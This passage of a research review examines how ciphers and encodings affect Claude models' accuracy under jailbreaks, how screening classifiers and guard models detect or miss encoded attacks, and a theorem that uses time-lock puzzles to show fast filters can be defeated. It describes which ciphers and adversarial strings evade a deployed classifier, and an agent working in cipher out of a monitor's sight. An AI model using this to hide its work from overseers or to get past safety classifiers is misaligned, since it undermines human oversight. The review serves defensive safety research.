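| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 18 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 27 | 24 | 18.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 17 | 18 | 11.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 11.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 2 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 6 | 7.7 |

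The fall is probably steeper than these figures show, because guessing raises the weaker models' scores. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 scored 64.6% without a jailbreak and 39.1% with one. If 25 points of each score came from guessing, Haiku lost 64% of its accuracy above chance, and Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 8%. Some of the ten prompting methods also gave the answer options in plain text after the encoded question, so a model that failed to decode the question could still pick a plausible option.

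Almost two thirds of the remaining 7.7% comes from CloningScenarios, a set of multi-step laboratory problems. Without it, the average for the strongest configuration is 3.5%. The reported baseline scores are all multiples of 1/33, so CloningScenarios probably has only 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points.

The CloningScenarios results also show how a relative measure can mislead. With maximum reasoning, the baseline score of Opus 4.6 rose from 75.8% to 97.0%, and its average score under the jailbreaks rose from 62.7% to 73.2%. The tax rose from 17% to 25%, even though an attacker would have received more correct answers. Testers therefore need a jailbroken model's actual accuracy as well as the tax to judge how useful it is. On all five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning was more accurate under the average jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 was without one.

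### Why the tax from ciphers falls gradually

The tax from jailbreaks without ciphers dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the next model up, and then mostly stayed below 10%. These jailbreaks usually leave the question in plain words, so a model only has to find it among the surrounding instructions and answer it. Every model above Haiku 4.5 could mostly do this.

With a cipher, the model has to decode the question first, and the 19 ciphers varied widely in difficulty. Leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the stronger models' performance, while a few elaborate schemes still reduced every model's performance considerably. Each stronger model could handle a few more ciphers than the last, so the average performance loss fell in small steps. The transcript audit, in which Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, fits this explanation.

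When Zhu and colleagues sorted each model's jailbreaks from lowest to highest tax, the tax stayed near zero at first and then rose steeply. The rise began later for stronger models. The average tax can therefore overstate the loss an attacker faces. For example, if a model loses 2% of its accuracy under each of 16 ciphers and 40% under each of three others, the average tax is 8%, but an attacker can choose a cipher that lowers accuracy by only 2%.

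An attacker's choice of cipher is limited because screening is most likely to detect the ciphers that reduce a model's accuracy least. In the same study, the elaborate ciphers that often got past Anthropic's deployed classifier reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. That loss may shrink as models learn to decode those ciphers too.

### Recall and reasoning

Models lost more accuracy on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need only recall. The researchers estimated how much reasoning a benchmark requires by comparing the models' accuracy when answering immediately with their accuracy under the best prompt that let them reason first. Reasoning added 1 point on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests knowledge, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. The average tax across all the models was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

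For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ranking the benchmarks by reasoning gave almost the same order as ranking them by tax (rank correlation 0.90, where 1 means an identical order). The correlation was 0.60 for Sonnet 4 and 0.30 for Haiku 4.5, which was probably the model most limited by decoding. The comparison uses only five benchmarks, which also differ in length and subject. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

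They propose, but did not test, a form of computational overload in which decoding takes capacity from reasoning and small mistakes then build up over several steps. A single misread word may not stop a model from recalling a fact, but it can ruin a calculation that depends on that word. Nikolić and colleagues found no such pattern in maths, where the two methods that reduced accuracy most did more damage on primary school problems than on competition problems. Those methods rewrote prompts instead of encoding them, so both results can be correct.

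Guo, Sleight and Roger, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models struggle to reason when they write their intermediate steps in cipher, even if they can translate that cipher accurately. A model that decodes a question once and then works in plain language avoids most of this difficulty. Of the ten prompting methods, telling the model to decode first most often worked best for Opus 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning. Answering directly most often worked best for Haiku 4.5, apparently because the model couldn't use the extra steps.

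### Added tokens as a predictor

The number of tokens that a jailbreak adds to a question gives a rough idea of its jailbreak tax, the drop in the model's ability when the jailbreak is used. Testers can count these tokens without running the jailbreak on the guarded model. They encode some harmless questions, add any instructions the jailbreak needs, and subtract the token count of the original questions from the total.

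Across all 28 jailbreaks, the rank correlation between added tokens and the tax was 0.69. It was 0.59 among the 19 ciphers and 0.72 among the other nine. A correlation of 0.59 means, very roughly, that in a random pair of ciphers, the one that adds more tokens also has the higher tax about 70% of the time. With only 19 ciphers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

The relationship was strongest on GPQA Diamond (0.85) and weakest on CloningScenarios (0.41). The median jailbreak added about 2,200 tokens to a GPQA question and nearly 16,000 to a cloning problem. The researchers suggest that when inputs are already that long, further tokens make little difference.

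They also tested whether strange text is harder for a model than long text. They measured *perplexity*, which is how poorly a model predicts each token from the ones before it, and found no significant correlation with the tax, even after controlling for length. They conclude that the tax comes from the text's length rather than its strangeness.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because perplexity is a poor measure of how familiar a cipher is. Some of the longest encodings replace letters with a small set of rare symbols. The resulting text is so repetitive that it soon becomes predictable, so its perplexity is low even if the model has hardly ever seen the scheme. Familiarity clearly matters, since Morse code takes many tokens but the stronger Claude models lose almost no ability when working in it. Token count is most useful for comparing encodings that are about equally familiar.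 The correlation also uses the loss of ability averaged over all the models, so it can't show how capable a model must be to work through a given cipher with little loss.

### Longer tasks carried out in cipher

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, but a harmful project may require many correct steps. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this kind of longer work using an *agent*, a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and delegating work to copies of itself. The agent was a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, and they gave it 30 open-ended biology tasks under each of nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers.

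At first, the agent decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text, where a monitor could have read it. The researchers then prompted it to work in cipher throughout. The average tax over the nine jailbreaks was 40.0%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question-answering benchmarks. The tax was 1.7% for a shift of thirteen letters and 60.7% for Morse code, so a model that reads an encoding easily can still perform much worse when working in it.

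The 40% figure could be too high or too low. The agent slipped back into plain text in a quarter to three quarters of its turns, depending on the cipher, and staying in cipher might have lowered its performance further. A more skilled attacker might have lost less performance. The average also includes four jailbreaks without ciphers, and the researchers think one of these did badly because its wording overrode the task, not because it made the model less able.

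### Evidence from other model families

All of these results come from one company's models answering harmless questions. These questions stand in for harmful requests, on the assumption that an encoding reduces a model's ability equally on both. Zhu and colleagues expect other model families to follow the same trend, but no direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

Two studies partly test whether more capable models keep more of their ability when working through an encoding. In Huang and colleagues' tests with random letter mappings, the stronger models in the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families kept more of their exam scores when the attack was most effective. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four sizes of the open model Qwen3 to communicate in an encoding. The versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters kept about 90% of their accuracy on GPQA Diamond,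 while those with 4 and 8 billion fell to roughly chance. All four were trained extensively in the encoding, so the result applies more to familiar encodings than to new ones.

Models other than Claude can also read simple encodings. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in Base64 and at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal. Both encodings are among the easiest for current models, so the elaborate ciphers that still greatly reduce Claude's performance remain untested on other models.

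## What a weaker screening model can detect

Even if a cipher barely reduces the guarded model's ability, the attacker still has to get the exchange past the screening model, which may not be able to read everything the guarded model can.

Recognising that a text is encoded takes much less skill than decoding it. A screening model that can recognise a cipher but can't decode it can still block a harmful message, though it will also block harmless messages in the same cipher.

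### Recognising an encoding without decoding it

A person who has never heard of Base64 can see that a long string of letters and digits with no spaces isn't prose, and a very simple program can detect it too.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a filter that measures only the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers break ciphertext into short fragments, so the average drops when a text is encoded. One English passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. With every letter shifted three places in the alphabet, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 per token. The filter treated anything below 2.92 as encoded. The guarded model has to tokenize its input anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

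The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain text and in five encodings, including Base64, binary code and a cipher that shifts each letter three places. With each of four tokenizers, it distinguished every encoding from plain text with 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens.

Despite its high accuracy, the filter probably flags too many plain prompts for a developer to block on this signal alone, though it could be used to pick out texts for a closer look. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. The filter is unlikely to have missed the same number of prompts in such different encodings, so nearly all the errors were probably plain prompts that it mistook for encoded ones. Since each comparison contained about as many plain prompts as encoded ones, the filter would have flagged about 0.8% of the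 plain prompts. With the best of the four tokenizers, the figure would be about 0.4%, which is eight times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's improved classifiers refuse.

The filter has trouble with Chinese and Arabic because they, like encoded text, need many tokens for their length. Zychlinski and Kainan propose a second check with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model trained mostly on English, to separate other scripts from encoded English. For messages that mix plain and encoded text, they apply the filter to a sliding window of five tokens. Neither fix would help with the word-substitution ciphers that Fang and colleagues used, because the ciphertext consists of ordinary words.

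### The argument for equal capability

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that recognising threats would require "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. They reasoned that a stronger model understands some inputs that a weaker filter doesn't, and that attackers will look for those inputs. A filter that can't decode Base64, they wrote, could not flag harmful requests or answers encoded in it. They expected the problem to grow as models improved, and thought that even skilled human reviewers might need help with disguised text.

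Base64 is a poor example for this argument because a filter can flag it without decoding it. The argument is stronger for steganography, which Wei and colleagues also mention. It hides a message inside text that looks innocent, so a weak screening model has nothing unusual to detect and will miss the message unless it can find the hidden meaning.

For encodings that look strange, two testable predictions follow from the argument. A screening model as capable as the model it guards should catch most encoded attacks, and a clearly weaker one should either miss them or block harmless text along with them.

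### Three prompted guards for one model

Huang and colleagues tested both predictions with their random letter mappings. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the guarded model, with one screen on its input and another on its output. Both screens were general-purpose models instructed to look for unsafe content but not trained for the task. The researchers allowed six tries for each harmful request. Without screens, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of these requests. They also sent 100 clearly harmless requests through the same encoding, with one try each.

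| Model used for both screens | Effect on attack success | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Down 9 points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Down to nearly zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down 10 points | 0% |

The two weaker models failed in different ways. GPT-4o-mini let most attacks through and still blocked some harmless requests. Haiku blocked nearly everything, which suggests it detected the encoding and treated it as a sign of danger without decoding the content.

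Huang and colleagues count Haiku's result as excessive refusal. But the harmless requests were encoded too, so the 96% doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. A developer willing to block all conversations in invented alphabets would be fairly happy with Haiku's behaviour.

The Sonnet result is harder to reconcile with the parity argument. Huang and colleagues had expected an equally capable guard to mitigate the attack properly, but it stopped only about one in seven of the requests that would otherwise have succeeded. The guard had the key to the cipher because it received the whole conversation, including the explanation of the letter mapping.

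A likely reason is that the guard and the guarded model had the same weakness. An attack reaches the output screen only if Sonnet has failed to refuse it. A second copy of Sonnet then has to judge the same encoded text, and whatever made the first copy miss the harm will often make the second miss it too. The refusal experiments showed that a model can read a text and still misjudge it.

The scoring may also make the guard look worse than it was. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer on three of the six tries, and the guard has an even chance of catching each one. It would catch all three only one time in eight, so the attacker would still succeed seven times in eight. The guard could therefore have caught a good share of individual exchanges even with a drop of only ten points.

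Using Sonnet as its own guard did not solve the problem in this test, even though the guard was as capable as the model it protected. It also tripled the cost, since every request required three calls to the model instead of one. The test provides little evidence about guards that developers have trained on encoded attacks.

### Trained classifiers that are weaker than the guarded model

Anthropic's classifiers are evidence against the parity argument's other prediction, that a clearly weaker screen must fail. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, as an exchange classifier for the much stronger Claude Opus 4. It screened for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It checked the request first, then checked the answer in batches of tokens as Opus 4 wrote it, so it could stop the answer partway through.

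They also tested a *two-stage cascade* that used less compute. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a second classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Only the second classifier could block an exchange. The first stage could therefore be weak and overcautious, because its false alarms used some extra computing time but didn't lead to refusals.

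The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second. If the second uses one unit per exchange it screens, the cascade averages 0.43 units per exchange, with 0.33 for the first stage and 0.1 for the second. Newer models and other optimisations reduced this further.

Red-teamers tried to find a single method that would make the guarded model answer eight questions about such weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

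| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |

A later production version that adds activation probes had a rate of 0.005, based on a single vulnerability.

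The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only two could be chance. The older system also guarded a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference. They also changed the questions and the payments to red-teamers when they tested the cascade.

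Still, these small classifiers made successful attacks on a much stronger model rare and refused fewer than one in a thousand real exchanges. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find methods that got past the cascade on most questions, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The red-teamers could use any method, so these rates aren't specific to encodings. But Cunningham and colleagues give a reason a weak classifier might detect disguised text. Requests that arrived in fragments often resembled ciphers once the guarded model reassembled them, and the researchers had trained their input classifiers to block ciphers. A classifier trained this way can respond to how a text looks as well as what it means.

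Training on a narrow subject probably helped too. Huang and colleagues asked their prompted guards to detect unsafe content in general, while Anthropic trained its classifiers on one group of weapons. But one test repeated an attack already known to work and the other counted how often people discovered a new one, so comparing the results can't show how much of the difference came from training.

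### Which ciphers pass a deployed classifier

Zhu and colleagues tested encodings more directly. They applied each of their 28 jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests, collected answers from three Claude models, and ran the exchanges through Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. The *evasion rate* is the share of exchanges the classifier didn't block.

The evasion rate was close to zero for most of the jailbreaks, including most of the ciphers. Some complex ciphers had rates between 52% and 92%, but they also reduced the guarded model's ability by about a third.

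This trade-off between evasion and ability didn't protect against every kind of attack. In one jailbreak without a cipher, a program searched for strings of characters that would mislead the classifier. The attack evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the guarded model's ability by less than 5%. The request stayed readable, so decoding played no part in the classifier's failure.

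The evasion rates for complex ciphers may overstate the danger. An exchange counts as evasion whenever the classifier lets it through, even if the guarded model refused or wrote nonsense, and the model is more likely to write nonsense when it handles a cipher poorly. Each rate is also based on only 25 requests per model, so one request changes it by four percentage points.

The low rates for the other ciphers don't show whether the classifier recognized the harmful content or just flagged the format, because all 25 requests were harmful. To find out, testers could send harmless biology questions in the same ciphers. They could also compare the classifier's results on ciphers that a model of its size can decode with those on ciphers that such a model can't.

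### Open guard models and ciphers

Many companies screen with open guard models, which anyone can download and run. Results for these models suggest that training a model to detect harm doesn't by itself teach it to be suspicious of ciphers.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two popular guard models, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters and WildGuard with 7 billion. They rewrote 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics in 19 encodings, and told each guard which encoding was used. For each of the 12 encodings that were ciphers or character codes, neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful requests, and in most cases they blocked none.

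WildGuard and Llama Guard were much stricter with harmless English than with harmful ciphertext. In plain text, WildGuard blocked 45 of the 100 harmless requests and Llama Guard blocked 23, presumably because the topics were sensitive. Claude 3 Haiku had done the opposite, blocking nearly everything in an unfamiliar encoding. Recognising a cipher is easy, but a guard won't necessarily block a message for being encoded unless someone trains or instructs it to.

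Both guards did much better when the encoding left the words mostly intact. They blocked 65% and 73% of the harmful requests when the encoding only reversed the word order, and Llama Guard blocked at least 79% in four of the five encodings that made minor changes to characters. The two guards sometimes disagreed. In one of those five encodings, Llama Guard blocked 85 requests and WildGuard blocked none, so one guard's results are a poor predictor of another's.

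Zhang and colleagues also asked why harmful requests got through. A guard may fail to read a request, or it may read it and still label it safe. More training on verdicts could fix the second problem but not the first. They looked for signs of the harmful content in the guards' internal states and found a few clear cases of the second problem, about 7 or 8 requests per 100 in one lightly disguised form. For the ciphers, they couldn't tell with this method which problem was responsible. The guards may have been unable to read many of them, since the general-purpose model that Llama Guard was built on could not decode 12 of the 19 encodings at all, and the one behind WildGuard could not decode 14.

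Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, compared six filters on ten attacks, one of which encrypts the request. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on similar topics. The first two columns of numbers show the results for the encrypted requests with GPT-4o as the guarded model, and the last two show how the filters handled ordinary text.

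| Filter | Encrypted requests flagged | Encrypted exchanges that passed both input and output checks | Plain harmful requests flagged | Plain harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 10% | 41% | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 13% | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 0% | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe (input only) | 0% | 100% | 97% | 12% |
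| OpenAI's o3 with instructions | 97% | 2% | 99% | 14% |

InjecGuard is the clearest example of a model detecting encrypted requests without understanding them. It flagged every encrypted request but fewer than half of the harmful requests in plain English. Its makers designed it to spot prompts that try to manipulate a model, so it probably reacted to the encryption. PromptGuard's perfect score is uninformative because it flagged every harmless request as well.

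The reasoning model o3 did well on both encrypted and plain text, as the parity argument predicts. But it took about seven seconds per conversation, compared with about 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard, and it had the second-highest rate of false positives. Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter. However, a developer has to pick a filter in advance, and in this comparison the filters that flagged nearly all encrypted requests either flagged many harmless requests or missed harmful ones in plain text.

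### Decoding with a separate tool

Ordinary software can decode a prompt before a screening model reads it, and it decodes Base64 perfectly. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small, fast guard that detected 7 of 100 harmful Base64 prompts on its own and all 100 when a program decoded them first.

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a similar tool in front of Llama Guard. The tool first tries to decode the message as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the message is in Zulu and, if so, translates it into English. Otherwise it tries every possible shift of the alphabet and keeps the version that a language detector rates most like English. With some extra training for Llama Guard, the system stopped 94% of jailbreak prompts across ten attack methods, compared with 58% for the best existing guard in the study. Removing the decoding step lowered DecipherGuard's rate by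 almost 19 percentage points. The published scores imply that the system blocked about 1% of harmless prompts.

For these encodings, a weak screen with a decoder can keep up with a much stronger guarded model, but someone has to add each decoder. Yang and colleagues wrote theirs for three encodings they knew attackers used, so the result doesn't show how the system would handle a fourth. Decoding also doesn't help when a prompt is disguised in some other way. *Reflex-Guard* detected none of 60 prompts that split a harmful request into parts.

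### Screening in many languages

Recognizing the encoding helps much less with languages than with ciphers. A screening model can easily identify a message as Bengali, but no developer could block Bengali for that reason, so the model has to understand the message.

A small screening model can match a larger one in English and still miss many more harmful requests in another language. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) reports results on 100 simple harmful requests in six languages. Its published scores imply that the version of Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion parameters caught 98 requests in English but only 61 in Bengali, while the version with 8 billion caught 98 in English and 91 in Bengali.

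Training can make up for some of the difference in size. In the same paper, a guard with 3 billion parameters caught 53 of the Bengali requests after standard fine-tuning and 82 after the researchers' full method, which trains the guard to reason before it decides. These tests contained only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the better guards also blocked more harmless ones.

Larger benchmarks include both kinds. The table shows F1 scores for judging answers on PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of harmful answers that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The figures come from *OpenGuardrails* (2025), except the last row, which Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report for their own guard in *HaloGuard 2.0*.

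| Guard | Parameters | English | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66.4 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 69.7 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74.5 | 44.4 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 8 billion | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 0.6 billion | 75.7 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual version | 0.8 billion | – | – | 83.1 |

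In these languages, a guard's training matters more than its size. The smallest Qwen3Guard beat Llama Guard 4 by about 21 points on average, at one twentieth of the size. Within the Qwen3Guard family, a model 13 times larger scored only about three points higher. The difference was similar for judging requests instead of answers, where *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports averages of 80.3 for the smallest version and 82.6 for the largest at a looser setting.

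HaloGuard's lead may be partly due to its training data, which came from the same project as the test. Most of the 17 languages also have plenty of text online, so the scores may not carry over to rarer ones. However, *CREST* (2025) found that a small guard did almost as well in low-resource languages it hadn't trained on as in the languages it had.

Lenin and colleagues also found a problem that could affect any screen given both the request and the answer. Their first English version had learned to judge the request and largely ignore the answer. When they gave it a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, it labelled both correctly in only 13.9% of cases. Further training on such pairs raised its average F1 on six English tests from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives by 38%. An exchange classifier with this fault would block a guarded model's refusals along with its harmful answers,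 so it would seem stricter and better at detecting harm than it is.

### The price of blocking whatever the screen can't read

A developer can close many channels at once with a simple rule that blocks any encoded text the screen can't decode. The cost depends on how often harmless users send such text:

added false positives = share of harmless exchanges with encoded text × share of those that the screen can't read

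Suppose 1 in 1,000 harmless exchanges contains encoded text that the screen can't read. The rule then adds 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate. A screen that previously blocked 0.05% of harmless exchanges would now block 0.15%, three times as many.

Most harmless encoded text is probably in a few standard formats such as Base64, which software can decode. If decoding tools could handle 80% of this text, the rule would add only 0.02 points.

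This calculation assumes that the screen never mistakes ordinary text for encoded text. If it made that mistake in 0.4% of cases, as the best version of the token-count filter probably did, it would flag about 4,000 ordinary exchanges in every million, four times the number that contain encoded text. A cascade avoids blocking most of these ordinary exchanges by sending flagged ones to a better classifier first. The extra load would be about 0.5% of traffic, which is small compared with the 10% that Anthropic's first stage already passed on.

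The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and the true share will vary widely between products. If 1 in 20 exchanges with a coding assistant contained encoded data that the screen couldn't read, the rule would add five percentage points, which few developers would accept. The false positives would also fall mostly on particular groups, such as programmers.

Classifiers like Anthropic's keep false positives low partly by blocking only a few dangerous subjects. A screening model can't identify the subject of a text it can't read, so a rule that blocks unreadable texts also blocks harmless ones, such as puzzles and software logs. An exchange classifier can narrow this rule by waiting for the guarded model's reply. If the reply is in plain language, the classifier can judge it, so the rule needs to block only exchanges in which the reply is unreadable too.

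## Theoretical limits on filters that use less computation than the model

Small classifiers can make successful attacks on a strong model rare without being guaranteed to catch every attack. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can exist for which attackers can easily write harmful requests that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. A filter here is any program that accepts or rejects a text, including a screening model. For such a model, no filter that fast can guarantee that it will catch every harmful request.

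### Puzzles that are quick to make and slow to open

The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which hide a message that anyone can recover, but only by carrying out a set number of steps one after another. In the best-known version, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner designed in 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed product of two primes.

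Take 77, which is 7 × 11. Start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16.

The puzzle's maker knows the factors 7 and 11 and can use them to skip the ten squarings. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power of 2^10, or 1,024. A rule from number theory lets the maker replace 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. To hide the number 9, the hour when the library opens, the maker adds it to 16 and publishes 25. Anyone who does the ten squarings also gets 16 and can subtract it from 25 to recover the 9.

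The number 77 is easy to factor and its sequence soon repeats, so a real puzzle uses a number hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. If a puzzle takes *t* squarings to solve, the solver's work grows in proportion to *t*, while the maker's grows only with the logarithm of *t*. Extra computers hardly help the solver, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Rivest (2019) makes this point in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* by asking, "Can two women have a baby in 4.5 months?" Nobody has proved that the solver has no shortcut, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades without success.

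In 1999, Rivest set a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he meant to last 35 years. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that a Belgian programmer solved it in 2019, after three and a half years of computing on an ordinary PC processor. A second team with specialised hardware needed about two months. Both had to do all the squarings, but each one took far less time than Rivest had predicted. A puzzle therefore fixes the number of steps, while the total time depends on how fast each step runs. Faster chips would not remove a filter's disadvantage if the model ran on them too.

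### What the theorem says

The theorem involves two programs that generate prompts. The innocent generator writes prompts an honest user might send, and the attacker's generator turns a harmful request into a disguised prompt. For any innocent generator with enough variety, there is an attacker's generator and a model such that the model gives harmful answers to the disguised prompts, but any filter that runs much faster than the model fails to distinguish them from innocent prompts. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure.

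The formal version, which also appears in a later revision of Ball and colleagues' paper, gives each party a time limit. In the table, *λ* is the security parameter (roughly the length of the cryptographic key), and *ε* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

| Party | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Innocent generator | Polynomial in *λ* for each token |
| Attacker's generator | Polynomial in *λ* for each token |
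| Filter | Well below *t*^*ε* in total |
| Model | About *t* for each token, times a polynomial in *λ* |

If *t* is a million steps and *ε* is 0.5, the filter can run for well under a thousand steps. The theorem guarantees that a suitable *ε* exists but doesn't give its value. It applies only to filters that use far less computation than the model, so it doesn't cover a filter that uses a fixed share of the model's time, such as a third, because a third of *t* is larger than *t*^*ε* once *t* is large enough.

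"Cannot distinguish" also has an exact meaning. Cryptographers measure a filter's *advantage*:

advantage = the difference between the share of disguised prompts it rejects and the share of innocent prompts it rejects

According to the theorem, this advantage shrinks towards zero as *λ* grows. If the advantage is at most 0.1 percentage points and the filter rejects 0.05% of innocent prompts, the filter can reject at most 0.15% of the disguised ones. A filter could still stop every disguised prompt by rejecting all prompts, but that would make the model useless.

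The model in the theorem also behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

### Why the filter runs out of time

A language model chooses its words partly at random. A very simple generator might flip one coin to choose between "the library" and "the museum", and another to choose between "opens at nine" and "opens at ten". Anyone who knows how the generator works can tell from "The museum opens at nine" how both coins landed. A long and varied prompt reflects many more flips. Recovering the flips is harder when the choices aren't equally likely, but Ball and colleagues designed a sampling method that handles this.

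In the proof, the attacker replaces the coin flips with a time-lock puzzle that contains the harmful request. The puzzle looks random to anyone who hasn't solved it, so the generator turns it into a prompt that looks like any other innocent prompt, with no strange string of characters for the filter to detect.

The model then recovers the flips from the prompt, treats them as a puzzle and spends about *t* steps solving it. If the solution is on its list of harmful requests, the model answers that request. Otherwise, it answers the visible prompt as usual. Harmful requests make up a small fraction of all possible messages, so an innocent prompt will rarely trigger this behaviour.

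The filter can also recover the flips, since the method isn't secret. But it can't distinguish a puzzle from real coin flips without solving the puzzle, which takes much longer than the filter has to decide. A fast filter that could distinguish them would reveal something about the contents of a locked puzzle, which contradicts the assumption that these puzzles are secure. More training data would not help, because there is no pattern the filter could learn to detect in the time it has.

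Ball and colleagues also proved versions of this result that hold even when the filter uses more computation than the model. The model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that the attacker uses, and no filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of efficient in cryptography, can detect the disguised prompts. These versions require weaker cryptographic assumptions but more help from the model.

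### Filters on the output

The paper has a separate theorem for filters that see both the prompt and the answer. Here the filter may run for longer than the model, so the difficulty comes from the kind of harm the theorem considers, not from a weaker filter.

Ball and colleagues assume a measure of harm that represents an answer's eventual real-world effects. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this measure when the model answers, and computing it may take far longer than either can run. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients.

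The proof again uses a time-lock puzzle, but this one is hidden in the answer and is much harder to open. For any model and prompt, there is a second model whose answers contain locked harmful content but which the filter can't distinguish from the first model's answers. Unlike the filter, the theorem's measure of harm can open the puzzle. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the measure would itself be a filter if it were computable.

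This theorem has little relevance to most jailbreaks, in which a user wants instructions in readable form. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. An attacker could conceivably open a locked answer, since the attacker may have days to work on it and the filter only a second, but the model would first have to produce such an answer.

The two theorems also don't prove that a system with both kinds of filter must fail. In the proof about input filters, the model answers the hidden request openly, so an output filter that recognises the harm could still block the answer.

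### What follows for deployed systems

The theorem shows that a vulnerable model can exist. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture by Gluch, states explicitly that the result does not show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken. The proof builds a new model that wraps an existing one and checks prompts for puzzles. It also assumes that the existing model would answer the harmful request if it were written in plain text. If refusal training makes that model decline the decoded request, the construction doesn't produce a harmful answer.

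Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but they argue that one counterexample is enough, because a filter imposed by an outside body without access to the model's weights has to work for every possible model. That argument is sound for a regulator that wants a guarantee about models it can't inspect, but weaker for a developer guarding a model it trained and can retrain.

They also point out that seemingly artificial flaws have led to real attacks. In 2016, someone stole more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The flaw had once seemed to be only of theoretical interest. This is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a model is to behave like the one in the proof.

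The proof also requires the filter to accept a wide variety of innocent prompts, because a service that accepted only a few fixed questions would leave too little variety to hide a puzzle. General chatbots can't restrict users to such a short list. Banning unreadable text would not help either, because the disguised prompts in the proof look ordinary.

Filters with access to the model's internal workings are outside the theorem, and Ball and colleagues see such access as necessary for safety.

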